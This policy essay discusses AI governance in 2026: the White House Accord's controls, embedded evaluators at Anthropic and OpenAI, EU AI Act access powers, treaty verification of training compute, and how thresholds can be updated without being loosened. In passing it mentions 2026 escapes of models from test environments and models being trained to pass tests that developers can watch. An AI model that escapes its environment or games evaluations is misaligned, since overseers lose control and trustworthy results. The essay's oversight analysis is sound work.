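On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the deadlines came on 3 December.

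| Layer | What it is for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from entering other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
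| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first the auditors may have little to check against. The standards are also internal, so if Northlake signed and set itself a low standard, its auditor could truthfully report that the controls worked.

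The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. According to the Accord, it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

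Scott Kupor, vice chair of the federal task force that Trump set up after the signing, said the government wouldn't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work". He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to check for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force was created on 4 October and is due to report about 120 days later.

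States have moved faster. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent evaluation. Validating auditors could matter a good deal, because almost anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor.

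### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy is more detailed than the Accord, but it rarely requires outside review. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

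The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its board, can also demand a review and must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers see a nearly complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. About once a year, another outsider checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

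Anthropic has sought more review than this. METR examined several of the company's risk reports in the year before October 2026, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

### Embedded evaluators

A reviewer who reads a finished report sees only what the company chose to include. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. He compared the team to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

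Anthropic has done more to carry out its promise. By mid-October, six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR may then say whether it thinks the removal was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. Readers can then learn that something is missing and whether METR objects. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, which has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, needs the company's approval to publish.

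OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, got deep access to OpenAI's systems but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what the company had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In its November agreements, OpenAI promised the evaluators METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models.

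Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators, which no law required, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The agreements are short pilots with limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. None of the evaluators will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of embedding them. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and METR will start with one large training run.

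The terms also leave OpenAI with a lot of control over the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But Apollo can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public already knows least about.

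Three safety researchers who had worked with outside evaluators before OpenAI recently dismissed them also called the agreements a retreat. OpenAI had accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, and formal access is much less useful if the people who know where to look are afraid to speak.

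Evaluators also need time. After the attack on Hugging Face, three researchers from METR and another non-profit investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they passed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A team with fairly good access for a year may find out more than one with perfect access for six days.

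### Who chooses and pays the assessor?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose all of these evaluators themselves. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks it to be. Finance has long had this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed.

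According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture wouldn't meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, but Anthropic would still decide which evaluators get access.

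Arden could solve more of the problem by charging every frontier developer a fee and letting its Office of Model Safety assign the assessors. Northlake would still pay, but it couldn't choose a lenient firm or drop a strict one. This would work only if there were enough qualified assessors, and many of the best already work with the companies.

### What the EU can demand

The European Union can already choose its own assessors. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Office needs to investigate a large-scale risk.

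The European Commission can demand broader access than OpenAI has offered any of its four evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access may include a model's weights, its source code, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the assessors do. This is useful because a developer that can watch a test can prepare its next model for it.

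When the Commission picks outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo would both have such contracts to declare. They wouldn't automatically be barred, but the Commission may often have to choose between the most experienced assessors and the most independent. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto one.

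In urgent cases, the European Commission can keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings if it has initial evidence of both a breach and a risk of serious damage. It can fine a developer as heavily for refusing access to a model as for breaking the AI Act's other rules on general-purpose models.

The Commission has started with milder measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office was hiring 38 more people, which isn't many for checking companies from several continents. The dispute over internal use also leaves it unclear which unreleased models the Office could inspect.

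### What could countries check about each other?

Countries that sign a treaty have no regulator above them that can demand access, but they could still verify some things today. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records if the host country let them in. They could also confirm that a data centre was idle, which would be enough to verify a short pause of the kind Bostrom suggests.

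It is much harder to check a limit on training while a data centre is running. A data centre with 100,000 chips could reach the draft superintelligence agreement's limit of 10^24 operations in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 10,000 seconds

or less than three hours. If the centre could legally serve customers all day, inspectors who only counted chips could easily miss a forbidden run. They would have to find out what the chips were computing.

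A thousand chips hidden at a small site could finish the same run in about 12 days while using only as much electricity as a large office building, so satellites would be unlikely to reveal them. Very few factories make advanced chips, so countries could track new chips from the start. They would have more trouble finding chips that companies and smugglers had already moved around the world.

Outsiders need new technology to check what a chip has computed without seeing the developer's code or the model's weights. Researchers have proposed methods, but no country has yet relied on one for its security. A method that works against a careless company might fail against a government that has spent a year looking for a way around it.

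Countries have good reasons for this secrecy. An inspector who can copy a model's weights can steal the model, and some data centres do military work. The people who drafted the agreement list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. Arms control offers a partial answer. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while covers hid the design. Inspectors could count chips in much the same way, but not test a model's abilities, because for that they have to use the model. They would also want to hide their test questions from the host, which could otherwise train its model to pass.

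Rivals could therefore agree on a compute threshold sooner than on a capability threshold, even though compute is a cruder measure of danger. That makes the draft agreement's reliance on compute more reasonable.

A treaty also needs a way to follow up on suspicions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see. In the convention's first 25 years, no country asked for such an inspection, although members accused each other of cheating. A country that suspected a secret AI training run might also hesitate, because a search that found nothing would embarrass it and its rival could demand a search in return.

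## How can definitions be updated without being weakened?

If a treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations on training runs, developers may later learn to build a dangerous model with less computation than that. Inspectors could then correctly confirm that a run stayed below the limit and still miss a dangerous model. Someone therefore has to keep definitions up to date. But anyone who can update a definition can also loosen it, and developers will often want it loosened.

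### Why definitions go out of date

According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability usually halves every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 5 × 10^25 after 16 months and about 1.25 × 10^25 after four years. It would be just as capable, but California's threshold would no longer cover it. Distillation can reduce the number of operations further.

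GPT-5 may be a real example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that developers once used about 100 times as much computation for a model's initial training as for the later stage that refines it. New methods for the later stage then allowed a model that cost $22 million to train to match one that cost roughly $202 million. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

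Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that is right and GPT-5 took no more than GPT-4.5, GPT-5 fell below California's threshold of 10^26, even though it was among the best models in the world in August 2025. Grok-3, which xAI had released six months earlier, was well above the threshold at 4.6 × 10^26. Estimates like the one for GPT-4.5 are typically off by a factor of about two, so GPT-5 might also have been above the threshold. Epoch expected OpenAI's next generation to use more computation than GPT-5.

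A model can become more dangerous without more training. "Reasoning" models give better answers by computing for longer before they reply, and a thousand copies working together may be able to do something that one copy can't. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count computation after the initial training.

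The original definitions left out some dangers. In March 2025, 18 months after its first policy, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. The escapes from test environments in 2026 exposed another gap in the definitions.

### Too many models, or the wrong ones

Training has become more efficient, but budgets have also grown, which causes the opposite problem. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be about a twentieth of the size of the largest run in two years.

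By mid-2025, Epoch had counted 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. For California's higher threshold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives median forecasts of about 30 models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These forecasts are very uncertain, and the low and high scenarios range from about 10 to 80 models by 2027 and from 61 to 528 by 2030. All of these figures include only notable models that are made public.

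A regulator can't examine every model equally well. Five assessors working for a year could give each of 30 models two months of one assessor's time, but each of 200 models only nine days.

People who call a compute threshold outdated may therefore want opposite changes. Some may want to lower it because training has become more efficient and smaller runs can now produce dangerous models, while others may want to raise it because the number of large models is growing and most of them may be harmless, and no single number solves both problems.

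A threshold could also adjust automatically. Arden might cover any model trained with more than a tenth of the computation used in the largest known training run. About 11 notable models would qualify in 2030, based on Epoch's median forecast. But the threshold would rise whether or not bigger models had become safer. If Heron can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it will still be able to after a rival trains a model 20 times its size. A relative threshold therefore suits duties that concern novelty, such as testing for unknown abilities, much better than duties that concern known dangers.

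### Who can change a definition?

| | Who proposes | Who approves | How fast | Does the public see reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Department of Technology | Legislature and governor | Recommendations every year, then the time it takes to pass a law | Yes, in a report and signed comments |
| EU | European Commission, after consulting national experts | Parliament and member governments, by not objecting | Three to six months after the Commission acts | Yes, in the published act |
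| 2025 draft treaty | Head of the technical body | The United States and China, at first | At once for 30 days in an emergency | The article on changes doesn't require it |
| Company policy | Management | The company's own leadership or board | As fast as the company likes | If the company chooses, usually afterwards |

#### California

The California Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The statute only lets the department recommend changes, although Curl writes that it can update the definition of a frontier model itself. The legislature then has to pass a bill, and new California laws normally take effect the following January. Evidence submitted just before the deadline of 1 June 2026 might therefore not change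 the law until January 2028, 19 months later.

The department has to weigh five factors:

- the thresholds in federal law and international standards;
- input from academics, companies, open-source developers and public bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to it;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

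The last three factors favour counting the operations used in training, since a developer can't know its model's abilities before training it. These are sensible aims, but they could lead the department to keep a simple measure that no longer identifies dangerous models. The first factor could also let in a looser definition from outside. If Congress adopted one, the department would have to follow it as far as was consistent with the purposes of California's law.

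#### The European Union

The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule that amends certain details of an existing law. Under the EU AI Act's *Chapter XI*, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. The delegated act then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months or revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

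The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. It has no deadline for doing so and has been slow to decide. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 in late July.

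A study for the Commission had already recommended fixed review periods and continuing assessment by experts (Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*). With fixed dates, the Commission would at least have to explain why it was leaving the number unchanged.

Even six months may be too long to wait for a tighter definition. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Anyone might therefore be able to download a dangerous kind of model before a new definition covered it.

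#### The draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows faster changes. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of its technical body can immediately change the limits on training, the number of chips that anyone may keep unmonitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

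Suppose a breakthrough cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, and the technical body lowers the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23. A country that wants to exploit the breakthrough can bring back the old limit a month later just by refusing to approve the new one.

The draft handles new training methods better, because it limits runs above 10^22 operations to techniques on an approved list. New techniques are blocked until someone has reviewed them, whereas a list of forbidden techniques would let them through until it was updated. This would delay some harmless research. The technical body could also exempt activities such as medical AI from the training limits, so the exemptions would need monitoring too.

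Other treaty proposals differ on how often to revise a threshold. Scholefield and colleagues cite one that calls for a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, and they also cite researchers who suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The proposals' lowest thresholds also differ ten-thousandfold, from 10^21 to 10^25.

#### Company policies

Companies can update their definitions fastest. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, three of them in the three months after version 3.0. This speed has made some improvements easy, such as the new threshold for state weapons programmes, but it also makes it easy for a company to loosen a threshold as a model approaches it.

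### The people who know most

Northlake will usually be the first to know that a definition no longer works. It will complain at once if the definition covers a harmless model, but it has much less reason to tell anyone if a new method lets it build a dangerous model below the threshold.

Selective reporting can weaken the rules even if Northlake never lies. Suppose ten of Arden's definitions are out of date, five too strict and five too lax. Northlake reports all five strict ones and only one of the lax ones. Arden confirms that all six reports are correct and fixes those definitions. Every change is justified, but the four remaining errors all favour Northlake.

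Arden needs its own way of finding the other four. The draft treaty offers one by letting inspectors see the code and data for medium-sized training runs. They could notice training becoming more efficient without relying on a developer to report it.

A self-interested proposal may still be right, so a proposer's motive is a good reason to look for missing evidence but doesn't settle whether the change is wise. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi. But the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who often warns about catastrophic risks, also supported revising it. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that independent experts who had helped write the EU's Code of Practice also wanted a higher threshold, along with regular reviews of the code.

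Companies can also gain from stricter rules. A large developer with 200 safety staff might welcome a duty that a newcomer with ten employees couldn't afford to meet.

### Which safeguards would work?

Suppose Northlake asks Arden to raise its compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^27. Arden could protect itself in several ways.

Arden could make definitions easier to tighten than to loosen by letting the Office of Model Safety tighten them alone but requiring a vote of parliament to loosen them. This helps offset Northlake's selective reporting. But some changes would tighten a definition in some respects and loosen it in others. If Arden replaced its compute threshold with a capability test, the law would start to cover Wren, the small model that Northlake distilled from Heron, and stop covering some large but harmless models. Arden would have to decide in advance how to treat mixed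 changes, because otherwise Northlake could call almost any loosening an improvement.

The main objection to one-way rules is that they preserve mistakes. If the Office has a 10% chance each year of adding a bad restriction, and nobody can ever remove one, the chance of at least one bad restriction after ten years is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

Loosening a definition should be difficult but possible. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, the ban came to cover risks close to zero, but Congress didn't exempt pesticide residues until 1996. If nobody can correct a rule, people may also abandon it altogether, which would be worse for safety than loosening it carefully.

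Arden could forbid loosening its definitions while a model meets a trigger. Anthropic replaced its threshold for AI research two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that its latest model had crossed it, and a rule like this would at least have delayed the change. The freeze would have to start before the official tests, because Northlake may already know from its own tests what they will find. But a large developer nearly always has a model in training, so a freeze on all changes might never end. A better rule would let the change go ahead but keep the old terms for models already in progress.

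Outside approval helps if the approver doesn't share the developer's interests. Arden's parliament is more independent than Northlake's board, but it may want Northlake to beat foreign rivals. The EU has a similar weakness, because the Council includes governments that want to help their own companies. But they can't raise the threshold by themselves, because the Commission has to propose the change.

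Publishing the reasons for a change makes a bad change more embarrassing. California plans to publish every comment on its definitions with the sender's name, so people will be able to see who asked for what. But it tells commenters not to include confidential information, which may exclude some of the best evidence about unreleased models. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of most new versions, but some of its reasons are very short. In May 2026 it said it had revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader would have to compare the two texts to find out whether the new threshold was stricter.

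Expiry dates force people to review a definition, but their effect depends on what happens when the date passes. If Arden's threshold expired with nothing to replace it, Northlake could get rid of it by delaying the vote. If a looser threshold expired and the old one returned, Northlake would have to show that the looser one had worked. The EU put an expiry date on the Commission's power to change the threshold, not on the threshold itself. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

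Finally, Arden could keep a general test for dangerous models that its definitions miss. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models the rules are meant for. It has recruited a panel of 60 independent experts who can alert it to such models. A general test lets the regulator deal with one surprising model without changing the rule for everyone. Developers can't predict the result as easily as they can count operations, so they need a right to appeal.

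### How American regulators let medical AI change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a related problem in medicine. A company may want to retrain its diagnostic software every few months, but a full review of every version would take too long. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to approve predetermined change control plans, which set out future changes to a device and how the company will test them.

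Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a company submits a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, gives a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

A hypothetical program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from new scanners. Before each release, the maker will test the new version on 2,000 images from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version must find at least 95% of the collapsed lungs and give no more false alarms than the old one.

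Under the plan, the company can send a new version straight to hospitals if it meets the 95% detection target and the limit on false alarms. If the company wants the program to look for lung cancer as well, it has to apply again, because the FDA approved the program for a different use. It would also have to go back to the FDA to lower the 95% target.

Arden could use a similar plan for Heron's frequent internal updates. Kwon and Casper point out that under the EU's rules, developers decide which changes are "material" enough to require a new assessment. Northlake and the Office could instead agree in advance on which changes count. A new version might go to staff without another review if it had no new tools and scored no higher than the last version on agreed tests of hacking and biology. Any other version would need the Office's approval.

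The comparison fails in an important way, because the FDA's plan keeps the standard fixed while the product changes. When an AI definition is outdated, the standard itself needs to change, and a plan written by the developer can't safely change it. The FDA also has X-rays with known diagnoses to test against, and it can judge a device by its stated use. Northlake can't list everything people will use Heron for, or test Heron on a set of real catastrophes. Even if Northlake plans to retrain Heron on new code, it can't plan for an ability that nobody expected the retraining to produce.

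### A model amendment clause

The sample agreement between Northlake and Arden had a very short rule for changes. The table gives a fuller version, with the reason for each line.

| Wording | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A change is a loosening if it would release any model from this agreement or from one of its duties. Any other change is a tightening. | This settles how to treat mixed changes. A new capability test is a loosening if it releases even one model. |
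| Northlake must tell the Office of Model Safety within 14 days if it has evidence that a definition misses a dangerous model. | Northlake would report definitions that are too strict anyway. This line covers the evidence it would rather keep to itself. |
| The Office may tighten a definition at once. The change stays in force until parliament votes on it, which parliament must do within 180 days. | The Office can act before a dangerous model spreads, and opponents can't defeat the change by delaying the vote. |
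| Only parliament may loosen a definition. At least 60 days before the vote, the Office publishes the evidence, the names of those who asked for the change, and a report by two assessors who have no business with any developer. | Legislators and the public see the reasons while they can still stop the change. |
| A loosening does not apply to a model that Northlake had started to train when someone proposed the change, or to later versions of that model, unless both assessors agree to release it. | Northlake can't rewrite a trigger that its next model is about to meet. Harmless older models can still get out one at a time. |
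| Every change ends after two years, and the earlier wording returns, unless parliament renews it. | Mistakes in either direction don't last by default. If a necessary tightening lapses, the Office can impose it again. |
| The Office may apply this agreement to any model as dangerous as those the definitions cover. Northlake may appeal to a court but must comply in the meantime. | This covers models like Wren, which may be dangerous despite taking little computation to train. |

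Under this clause, parliament could still raise the threshold to 10^27 operations if the assessors' report persuaded it. Heron, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, would stay covered unless both assessors agreed to exempt it. If Northlake later trained a dangerous new model with 5 × 10^26 operations, the Office could use the general test to cover it. After two years the threshold would go back to 10^26 unless parliament voted to keep the higher one.

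The clause can't stop parliament from repealing the whole agreement, which parliament might want to do if a rival country were catching up. Arden could make repeal harder by putting the clause in a treaty, but might then need another government's consent to correct a mistake.
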